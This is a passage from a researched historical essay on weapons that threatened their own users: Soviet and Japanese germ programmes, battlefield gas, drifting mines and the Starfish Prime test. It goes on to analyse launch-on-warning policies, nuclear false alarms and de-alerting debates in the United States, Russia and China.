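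Counts of the dead vary slightly. Soviet doctors who defended the meat story in the United States in 1988 reported 64 deaths, and the compensation list has 68 names. Meselson and colleagues count 66 because they leave out three of those people, whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis, and add one unidentified man. They estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

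Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city of Sverdlovsk. That estimate looks far too high. In a ceramics workshop nearly three kilometres downwind, about 2 per cent of the workers died. The same rate across the whole city would have meant 24,000 deaths, and the plume was much too narrow to cover all of it.

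The leadership in Moscow must have known something serious had happened. According to the National Security Archive, US intelligence later found possible signs of an accident in images and intercepts from that spring. The signs included roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. As in 1937, fear of the germs led the authorities to move them but not to give them up. They closed the production plant and transferred its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

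### Why Moscow went on

Zilinskas reports that in the late 1960s, a few years before the programme expanded, Soviet commanders considered closing it because it had achieved little and nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. American officials were making much the same argument about their own programme.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did the most to rescue the Soviet biological weapons program. Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the country lagged badly. He is supposed to have said that nobody would fund medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several of his former colleagues thought he had no personal interest in the weapons. Smirnov, who ran the military side, was interested in them, and Brezhnev's Politburo left most military questions to the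 generals.

Soviet officials also disbelieved Nixon's public renunciation of germ weapons, though it was real. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing such weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. The longer history he wrote with Milton Leitenberg suggests that a false belief about American anthrax production may have led the Soviet Union to expand its own production massively, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

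Fear of blowback may still have influenced the choice of germ. Many of the scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed believed that China would be the target. Zilinskas reasons that smallpox would have been a poor choice there, since China bordered the Soviet Union and the disease could easily have spread to other neighbours, such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, where vaccination was patchier. He thinks Marburg virus, which the programme did turn into a weapon, would have made more sense. (He calls Marburg noncontagious, but it does spread through contact with body fluids, though much less easily than smallpox.) Smallpox would have been better suited to the United States, which was an ocean away and where a contagious disease could have killed the survivors of a nuclear war. None of the interviewees had the clearance to see real war plans, so this is informed guesswork.

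Nearly all Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox, so the state had less reason to fear its own smallpox weapon. But the programme also increased the danger at home by seeking strains of plague that common antibiotics would not cure, since Soviet doctors would have needed those antibiotics after an accident.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to its offensive biological weapons programme. The Defence Ministry never opened its biological institutes to outsiders, and since 1999 the Russian government has denied that the programme was ever offensive.

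### Japanese troops in Zhejiang

Japan's army may have suffered more from its own germ weapons than any other army. Unit 731, led by the army doctor Ishii Shiro, experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria and later attacked Soviet troops and Chinese cities. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes most of these attacks as field trials. During the first, in 1939, a Japanese soldier spilled contaminated liquid on himself while pouring it into a river that Soviet troops drank from, and died of typhoid. In October 1940, aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo, and 106 people died. Tsuneishi considers even this a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. A few months later, Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading a disease on purpose was harder than he had once thought.

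In 1942 the attacks grew to the size of a combat operation. During the campaign in Zhejiang province, the unit spread mainly cholera, and Japanese troops then overran ground it had contaminated. Tsuneishi reports more than 10,000 casualties and more than 1,700 deaths among Japanese soldiers.

Both figures come from one prisoner, a Japanese medic whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He told his interrogators that he had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing, and that he believed the real number of deaths was considerably higher because officers habitually understated unpleasant figures. He had no obvious reason to invent a Japanese disaster, but he was recalling other people's numbers two years later. Nobody can check them against the unit's files, because the Japanese authorities destroyed many of the documents after the surrender. Cholera and dysentery also spread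 naturally among armies, so even an accurate count of the sick would not show how many the weapon had infected. The attack probably did rebound badly on the Japanese, but neither number deserves much confidence. Some of the victims were probably not Japanese soldiers, and Tsuneishi offers no estimate of Chinese deaths.

Japan kept developing biological weapons after Zhejiang, even though the army's general staff had lost all confidence in them, according to Tsuneishi. Ishii's unit came under pressure to find a method that would hurt the enemy more reliably and keep Japanese troops safe. By the end of 1944 it had a pottery bomb designed to scatter plague-infected fleas, and in early 1945 it was collecting rats and breeding fleas in earnest. Tsuneishi adds that only better communication among the troops could have prevented another Zhejiang. This suggests that secrecy was part of the problem,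 and that the soldiers had marched into the area without knowing what their own side had spread there.

### Gas at Loos and afterwards

The British army learned in 1915 that gas could harm the side that released it. Britain had condemned Germany for using gas earlier in the war, but then adopted it to support an attack at Loos in northern France, according to the National Army Museum. The plan for 25 September called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, *The Battle of Loos, 1915* reports. In places the wind blew the gas back into the British trenches, and 2,632 British soldiers became gas casualties. The University of Glasgow's *The Fallen* adds that the gas hung over the ground the troops had to cross and lingered in the German trenches they were supposed to hold.

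The start was embarrassing but not very deadly. According to an account reposted on RallyPoint, an online forum for American soldiers and veterans, seven of the 2,632 died. War History Online's *When the British 1st Used Poison Gas* puts British casualties in the whole battle at more than 60,000, and reproduces a photograph of smoke and gas drifting over a British attack on 13 October, less than three weeks later. A general losing men on this scale had little reason to give up gas just because some of it had drifted the wrong way.

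Armies instead looked for better ways to deliver gas. From 1916 they relied more and more on artillery shells, which released the gas among the enemy and depended much less on the wind. Armies gained more control over gas and used more of it.

Blowback was a much smaller problem by 1939, yet the main armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. One explanation is fear of retaliation. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country would observe the ban on gas and germs, but was fully prepared to use both on an aggressor's own soil if the aggressor used them first. Zilinskas says that the civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion because it revealed that the Soviet Union had such weapons. But the threat matched Soviet legal policy, since Moscow treated the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as a promise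 not to use such weapons first, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. President Franklin Roosevelt made a similar promise and threat for the United States in 1943.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from wars in which one side could not retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, but neither used it against an enemy that had a large stock of gas.

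Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why Britain held back from using gas. By the summer of 1944 Germany had lost control of the air and was less able to hit back at British cities. That July Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold assessment of whether to drench Germany with gas, and they advised against it. They doubted that it would decide the war, and they still expected German reprisals. Many officers had disliked gas since the First World War because it forces an army to fight in masks and protective clothing and contaminates ground that it may want to cross. A weapon that hinders its user's own advance is only partly under control, but these officers were concerned about the usefulness of gas, which is very different from being terrified of their own weapon.

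Law and moral taboo are harder to assess. The Geneva Protocol by itself explains rather little, since the United States refrained from using gas without having ratified it, while Italy ratified it and used gas anyway. Revulsion against gas was widespread, and Roosevelt seems to have shared it. But revulsion cannot explain why Germany didn't use gas in battle, because the Nazi state was murdering people with gas in its camps during the same years.

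Two wartime episodes suggest that governments gave little weight to the danger gas posed to their own side. In 1940 the British government prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard bombs, and more than 80 Allied servicemen died from the gas. The Allies still kept their stocks in Europe for retaliation. On balance, fear of the enemy's gas explains the restraint better than fear of one's own gas does.

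### Mines that drift

Nobody can steer a drifting mine once it leaves the ship. Navies had used mines since the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed what large numbers could do. The Russian minelayer Yenisei struck one of her own mines and sank in the first days of the war. Mines that had come loose kept sinking boats after the war ended, and the Chinese delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed hundreds of Chinese people.

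The conference agreed on a convention, whose text the U.S. State Department has published. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. The treaty therefore makes a weapon's legality depend on control more directly than any other case here does.

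However, the governments' stated motive in the preamble was to make war less severe and to protect peaceful shipping. lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, likewise traces the treaty to the wish to protect neutral trade and to spare merchant ships from attack without warning. The great naval powers also owned large merchant fleets, so they were partly protecting their own ships.

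They gave up very little in return. A ship fleeing a stronger enemy can drop mines in its wake, but these only need to stay live until the pursuer has passed. After an hour, a loose mine is nearly as likely to sink its owner's ships as anyone else's. Anchored minefields, which were far more valuable to a navy, remained lawful. The later bans on landmines and cluster munitions, unlike this convention, outlaw the weapons themselves.

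Even so, governments left themselves plenty of freedom. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined the convention, so one outsider released all the others. As a result, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, including both world wars.

In August 1914, within two days of declaring war, Britain lost the cruiser Amphion to mines that a German ship had just laid off the Suffolk coast. The explosions also killed German sailors whom the Amphion had rescued from the minelayer. Navies laid more than 200,000 mines during the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany and then Britain began using magnetic mines, which lie on the seabed and go off when a steel hull passes overhead. The convention did not cover these because it applies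 only to mines that explode on contact.

The one-hour limit has nevertheless survived, probably because it is easy to obey. Naval lawyers and officers repeated it in the San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law of war at sea.

### A bomb in space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse blacked out streetlights in Hawaii, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*. The damage in orbit was more serious. The explosion released vast numbers of electrons, which the earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, attributes the loss of seven satellites within months to this radiation, mostly through damage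 to their solar cells. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, failed first, after receiving about 100 times the dose its designers had expected.

Many of the electrons from Starfish lasted for years. James Van Allen, who had discovered the natural radiation belts, was among the American scientists who had predicted that any extra radiation would disappear within a few days, as Time reported in the year of the test.

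The government had less excuse than this suggests, because officials knew how the danger worked four years before Starfish Prime. In 1958 a Navy task force secretly exploded three nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic to find out whether trapped electrons could serve as a shield against missiles. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, reports that Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told the president that November that the electrons might damage electronic equipment in space and make the region temporarily lethal to people. Even so, officials badly underestimated how strong Starfish Prime's effect would be and how long it would last.

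This time the harm did lead to restraint. President Kennedy had approved preparations for another high-altitude test, Urraca, planned for early August. Officials cancelled it "to avoid further damage to orbiting satellites", according to an editorial note to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test*, from heise online, says instead that the government cancelled a test planned for an altitude of 1,000 kilometres after international criticism. Both accounts may be true, since some critics were worried about the same radiation.

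The government's next steps fit the official reason fairly well. In October and November 1962 the United States carried out four more high-altitude tests, all much lower than Starfish Prime. If the government had been mainly concerned about criticism of nuclear tests, it should have cancelled these too. The Soviet Union also carried out high-altitude tests that autumn. Stassinopoulos found that the electrons from one of them, over Kazakhstan, faded in months or even weeks because they entered a different part of the magnetic field.

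In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty owed more to public alarm about radioactive fallout than to Starfish Prime. But *The Province of All Mankind* argues that the danger to satellites and astronauts was reason enough to stop testing in space. Both superpowers were coming to depend on satellites, and a nuclear explosion in orbit damages them no matter who owns them. Both sides also gave up little by stopping, because the proposed electron shield against missiles had never become a working defence.

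Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962. That restraint has looked less secure since 2024, when American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

### Maas's survey

The cases so far are all dramatic, and a longer list might give a fairer picture. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas wanted to know whether holding back from advanced AI would be feasible if it proved necessary. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.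 He also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed, but rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. When they do, they tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. He therefore regards his list as a low estimate.

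Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because someone who looks for restraint will find many technologies that failed for other reasons. Maas includes the electric cars of the 1900s, which buyers abandoned partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, and a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. He also includes biological weapons programmes that were "slowed or limited in their efficacy". The Soviet programme did slow down in the 1960s, but nobody had decided to hold it back. Zilinskas attributes the slowdown partly to the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories had crippled Soviet genetics.

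Maas admits that motives are hard to establish, and that in some cases people dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds only a few cases in which governments acted out of real concern about risks, treaties, their reputation or public pressure. Fear of losing control would account for only some of those. The nuclear-powered cruise missile that the United States abandoned in 1964 is a possible example. There was good reason to fear it, because it would have trailed radioactive exhaust over any friendly country on its route. But by then the United States also had ballistic missiles that could do the same job faster.

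Such a list shows that restraint is possible, even for weapons that looked promising at the time. It can't show how often restraint happens, because that would also require counting the dangerous technologies that governments considered and went on to build, and nobody has a complete list of those.

The cases in the table have their own selection problem, since each involves a weapon that could harm its user. In these cases, governments accepted firm limits on their own conduct mainly when they gave up little by doing so. When they valued the weapon or believed a rival was building it, they usually tried to make it safer for themselves.

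| Case | What could escape | Value to its holder | What the holder gave up | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Anthrax, plague and smallpox, through accidents or after an attack | High in the eyes of their sponsors, as a secret weapon for a major war | Some dangerous sites, and perhaps contagious germs for use against China | The programme outlived its accidents; Yeltsin ordered it closed in 1992, but the military institutes remain secret |
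| Japanese germ weapons | Cholera, dysentery and plague among advancing troops | Doubtful after poor results | Nothing; the army looked for a safer method | No restraint; work continued until 1945 |
| Gas in the First World War | Chlorine that the wind blew back | A hope of breaking through the trenches | Nothing; armies turned increasingly to shells | No restraint |
| Gas in the Second World War | Gas on ground that one's own troops had to cross, or from stocks hit in a raid | Limited in battle, higher as a threat of retaliation | First use against enemies who could reply in kind | Yes in Europe, but Japan used gas in China |
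| Drifting mines | Loose mines that could sink any ship | Low after the first hour | Mines that stay live for longer than an hour | The convention never strictly applied, but the limit survives in naval guidance |
| Nuclear tests in space | Radiation trapped around the earth for years | Modest, and less than the value of satellites | One test in 1962, then all tests in space in 1963 | Yes, so far |

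## How far have nuclear powers limited launch on warning?

Under launch on warning, a leader has a few minutes to judge whether an attack that has not yet landed is real. The danger lies in that hurried decision, because a nuclear missile normally goes where its crew sends it. Germs, gas and radiation, by contrast, can spread out of control after release.

### From detection to decision

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The timetable below mostly follows *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch procedures.

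| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites see the heat of the rocket engines and alert the command centres |
| The next few | Duty officers judge how likely a real attack is and bring in more senior people, up to the president |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight, which gives a second and independent confirmation |
| 10 to about 23 | Officers brief the president on his options and he decides |
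| 23–25 | Last moment to order the silo-based missiles out |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

The deadline comes before impact because the American missiles have to get clear of their silos. The Pentagon's command centre needs about a minute to turn the president's choice into a coded message of some 150 characters. Launch crews then check the codes, enter the number of the strike plan and turn their keys, and the missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them. American planners allowed at least five minutes for the whole sequence, according to War on the Rocks. In a 1975 report later published by the National Security Archive (2019), RAND put the time from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes.

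Estimates of the president's share of this time vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives him less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives him two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because they assume officers would spend different amounts of time checking the alarm.

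Submarine missiles can leave even less time, depending on where the submarine is. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that Russian submarines in their usual patrol areas were about 25 minutes' flight from American targets, while American submarines could hit Moscow in 15 minutes or less. In most scenarios, American satellites and radars would both confirm an attack 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not get confirmation from two kinds of sensor until 15 or even 10 minutes before impact, which leaves almost no time to talk and send an order.

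A submarine takes longer than a silo to fire its missiles, about 15 minutes after the order by Knight-Boyle's estimate and 12 by NTI's. But the delay puts the missiles at little risk, because an enemy would struggle to find the submarine.

### Why silos create pressure to fire early

Silos cannot move and the enemy knows where they are, so once missiles became accurate enough to destroy them, a president who waited for proof of an attack risked losing the weapons he needed to retaliate. In 1968, a history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines that might attack the silos. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979 to save its Minuteman missiles from such an attack.

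The main purpose of launch on warning was deterrence, since an enemy who expects to hit empty silos gains little by attacking them. Podvig adds that the option can be calming, because a government that thinks it can launch its missiles in time has less reason to strike first. Knight-Boyle quotes a darker view from William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, who describe American policy as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

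The United States could lose its silo-based missiles and still retaliate, because most of the warheads likely to survive a first strike are on submarines. The option to launch on warning therefore protects missiles the country could do without.

Americans and Russians use "launch under attack" differently. In American usage it means practically the same as launch on warning, in which the president fires after sensors report enemy missiles but before any of them has landed. Russian officers usually mean firing after the first nuclear explosions on their own soil, while the rest of the attack is still on its way. The Russian version protects better against false alarms than the American one, because a computer fault that can make a missile appear on a screen is much less likely to produce convincing evidence of a nuclear explosion. Both differ from riding out an attack, in which a state absorbs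 all of it and retaliates with whatever is left.

### The Soviet plan to wait

In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet missile designers quarrelled so bitterly over strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a government commission settled it in favour of riding out an attack before retaliating, and officials considered launch on warning but rejected it. His account relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any documents about the accidents and alarms are available.

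The Soviet Union had less to gain from launch on warning than the United States did. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars also stood too close to the targets to detect an attack early, and satellites could not add much warning time. But Soviet designers also built their launch procedure to avoid relying on the warning system, which its operators knew was unreliable.

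In peacetime, the Soviet system physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the duty officer at the General Staff connected the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could use their briefcase terminals to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without launching any missiles. The General Staff then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond, for example if a single missile had landed and they thought it was an accident.

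In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards firing while an attack was still under way. It hardened its forces so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit the neighbouring silos, but the decision to launch still depended on detecting explosions.

Waiting was risky because the first warheads might kill everyone who could give the order. Perimeter, a backup system, was meant to deal with this by automating the transmission of the order. Special rockets would broadcast launch commands directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. A reserve command post could start the transmission only if it had received the preliminary command, confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

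It is still unknown how much freedom the officers in that post had. The Soviet Union considered but never used a fully automatic "dead hand" mode, in which the leadership would have switched the system on in a crisis after warning the enemy. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who received a doubtful alarm could activate the system and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. His argument is consistent with the rest of the Soviet procedure, but Perimeter replaces one danger with another, since a few isolated officers in a bunker might have to decide whether to launch. The American launch expert Bruce Blair was uneasy about this when he learned of the system, according to the National Security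 Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). RAND lists the possibility that Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", falsely indicates an attack among three ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin.

The Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States. So while Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders, it could not reassure Americans who feared that Moscow might launch too hastily.

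### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers dealt with possible attacks in up to three conferences. Duty officers held the first to examine a suspicious signal, and the second brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the third, the missile attack conference, included the president. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 conferences of the first kind in 1979 that dealt with possible threats to North America. There were four of the second kind from the start of 1979 to the middle of 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

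On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. The alarm ended once it was clear that the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

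A famous story dates from either that day or the following June. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke him with a call at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told the story in his memoirs and blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number 2,200 fit June better, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and was caused by a fault that put twos where there should have been zeros.

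NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines to the other command posts, and these normally reported zero missiles. On 3 June a 46-cent chip failed and began inserting twos into them at random. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

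The officers concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. But there had been some confusion after the officers recognised the error, and the senators also wondered whether the same people would have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less comforted, because the alarm might have gone further if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

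The private papers show that officials took the problem seriously. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, traced three false warnings in two weeks to the same component. Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts from other causes, but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Leonid Brezhnev secretly protested to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". American officials drafted a reply that called parts of his message inaccurate and unacceptable.

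These alarms led to some restraint. NORAD redesigned its test message so that it no longer mentioned numbers of missiles, and under most conditions SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before sending crews to their bombers. According to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs went further in June 1980 and forbade commanders to move forces or raise their readiness on unconfirmed computer-generated warnings. The president still had the option to launch on warning, which the Carter and Reagan administrations were writing into war plans and official policy in these same years.

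### The Soviet and Russian alarms

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier reported several missiles coming from the United States. Its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not confirm the launches visually and reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the new system made mistakes.

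Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, as earlier alarms had, but he finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. At most it could have led to the preliminary command, after which the Soviet Union would still have waited for explosions before launching. His argument depends on the procedure working as designed in one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so Petrov's judgement may have mattered more than Podvig thinks.

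The alarm of 25 January 1995 is harder to reconstruct. Norway launched a large research rocket towards the North Pole, and a Russian radar picked it up. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, President Boris Yeltsin and two military leaders followed the rocket on their briefcase terminals for about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes short of a deadline. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after.

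A less famous case shows that Soviet officers could disregard their own machines. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not obey.

Podvig's earlier article argues that the overall risk of a mistaken launch could be higher in the United States. The American warning system makes fewer serious errors, but its operators trust it more than the Soviets trusted theirs, so they might be less likely to question a convincing false alarm. Podvig likewise opposed American help to repair Russia's decaying warning network in the 2000s, because it could restore confidence in the network faster than it improved the network's reliability.

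### Three limits on alert

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, in the speech that also announced his withdrawals of short-range nuclear warheads. This was a real change, because crews had stood ready to take off within minutes and putting the bombers back on alert would take far longer than a false alarm lasts. The Soviet Union could not directly match this step because it had never kept its bombers on that kind of alert. Bombers were also the least worrying weapons to launch on a mistaken warning because, unlike missiles, they could turn back. Bush left most land-based missiles on alert.

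In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. In peacetime, American land-based missiles now have targets in the open ocean, so one that launched itself would probably land there. The pledge doesn't protect against a mistaken launch order, because crews enter the strike plan, which gives the missiles their real targets, as part of their normal two-minute launch procedure. Reversing the pledge therefore adds practically no delay.

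President Barack Obama's 2013 nuclear employment guidance stated that a surprise attack to disarm the United States had become much less likely. It directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, but to keep the ability. President Joe Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States did not rely on launching under attack to retaliate credibly, but it also kept the ability. An American policy document that Podvig quoted in 2006 had already stated that the United States did not rely on the option, but that the option usefully complicated Russian calculations.

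### The case for taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means physically changing weapons so that nobody can fire them quickly, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. The argument for it is that a delay of hours or days gives someone time to discover a false alarm. Designers can anticipate and block a malfunction or a rebellious crew because these produce an unusual sequence of events. A convincing false alarm produces the same sequence as a real attack, so the system prepares to launch even when every safeguard works as it should.

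Critics reply that de-alerting would make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides had stored their warheads apart from their missiles and relations then broke down, each would be tempted to remount its warheads first, because the side that finished early could attack an enemy that could not yet retaliate. Even a defensive move would look like preparation for a strike. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) describes this debate as one between those who fear hair-trigger launches and those who put deterrence first.

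Podvig accepts the objection where each side can see what the other is doing, and he thinks it also applies to partial measures. When he modelled a cut to 500 warheads on alert on each side, fewer Russian missiles survived an American first strike than with the forces of 2005, which would have given Russia more reason to fire early.

His solution was for each country to take its missiles off alert in secret and bring them back at irregular intervals. An attacker could never know when to strike, and there would be no public stand-down that countries might race to reverse. Secrecy would not weaken the protection against accidental launch. A government could do this alone, without a treaty. But it would not reassure either side, since each must assume the other is fully ready. Commanders would also have to accept that their land-based missiles might be unusable during a real attack, which they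 have been unwilling to do.

In his article for the Carnegie Endowment, Admiral Winnefeld proposed a smaller change that would give the president the option to order a delayed response. He feared a launch on a false alarm, but also that time pressure could make a president fail to answer a real attack. The missiles would stay ready, but the president would not have to choose between firing at once and doing nothing.

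### Where policy stands now

The United States still keeps the option to launch on warning. Knight-Boyle describes the American system in 2025 as working much as it did in the Cold War, with land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. The president may instead wait for the attack to land, and nothing in the procedure makes a launch automatic.

Russia's stated policy has moved closer to launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such a statement may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. He suspects that the basic procedure hasn't changed, because the geography that made waiting attractive to Soviet planners hasn't changed either. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*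 translates a news report that Russia has modernised Perimeter.

China is making the largest change. It long kept a small force meant to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that it is probably working towards an "early warning counterstrike", which closely resembles launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to a quick response, and in December 2024 it practised firing several missiles in rapid succession. The Pentagon hedges most of these judgements and expects the work to continue through the decade. According to the Miami Herald, a Chinese government white paper does not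 use the term "early warning counterstrike" but says the country is improving its early warning and "rapid response".

It is unclear whether China has good protection against false alarms. US operators look for agreement between satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find little sign of such a rule in Chinese military writing. Chinese researchers seem more interested in merging data from many sensors, sometimes with AI, into a single rapid assessment. This can reduce errors from any one sensor, but it also makes it harder for an officer to see whether two independent systems agree. The evidence is thin because China is unlikely to publish its launch rules in technical journals.

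Some Chinese experts worry about error. In 2021, a writer in the army's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Presidents Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that year to keep AI out of launch decisions, though people can still make those decisions in a hurry. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the agreement helpful.

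Fear of error has led nuclear powers to improve their checks, but seldom to give up launch on warning. In 1979 and 1980, when recent false alarms had privately worried officials, the US government tightened its procedures but kept the option to launch. It took its bombers off alert only in 1991, when the Soviet threat was fading and readiness seemed worth less. The Soviet Union came closest to giving up launch on warning, but it also had the least to gain from it. China's earlier willingness to wait looks similar, since it began preparing to fire sooner once it had the satellites, radars and silos to do so.

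## When have nuclear powers locked or withdrawn weapons to keep hold of them?

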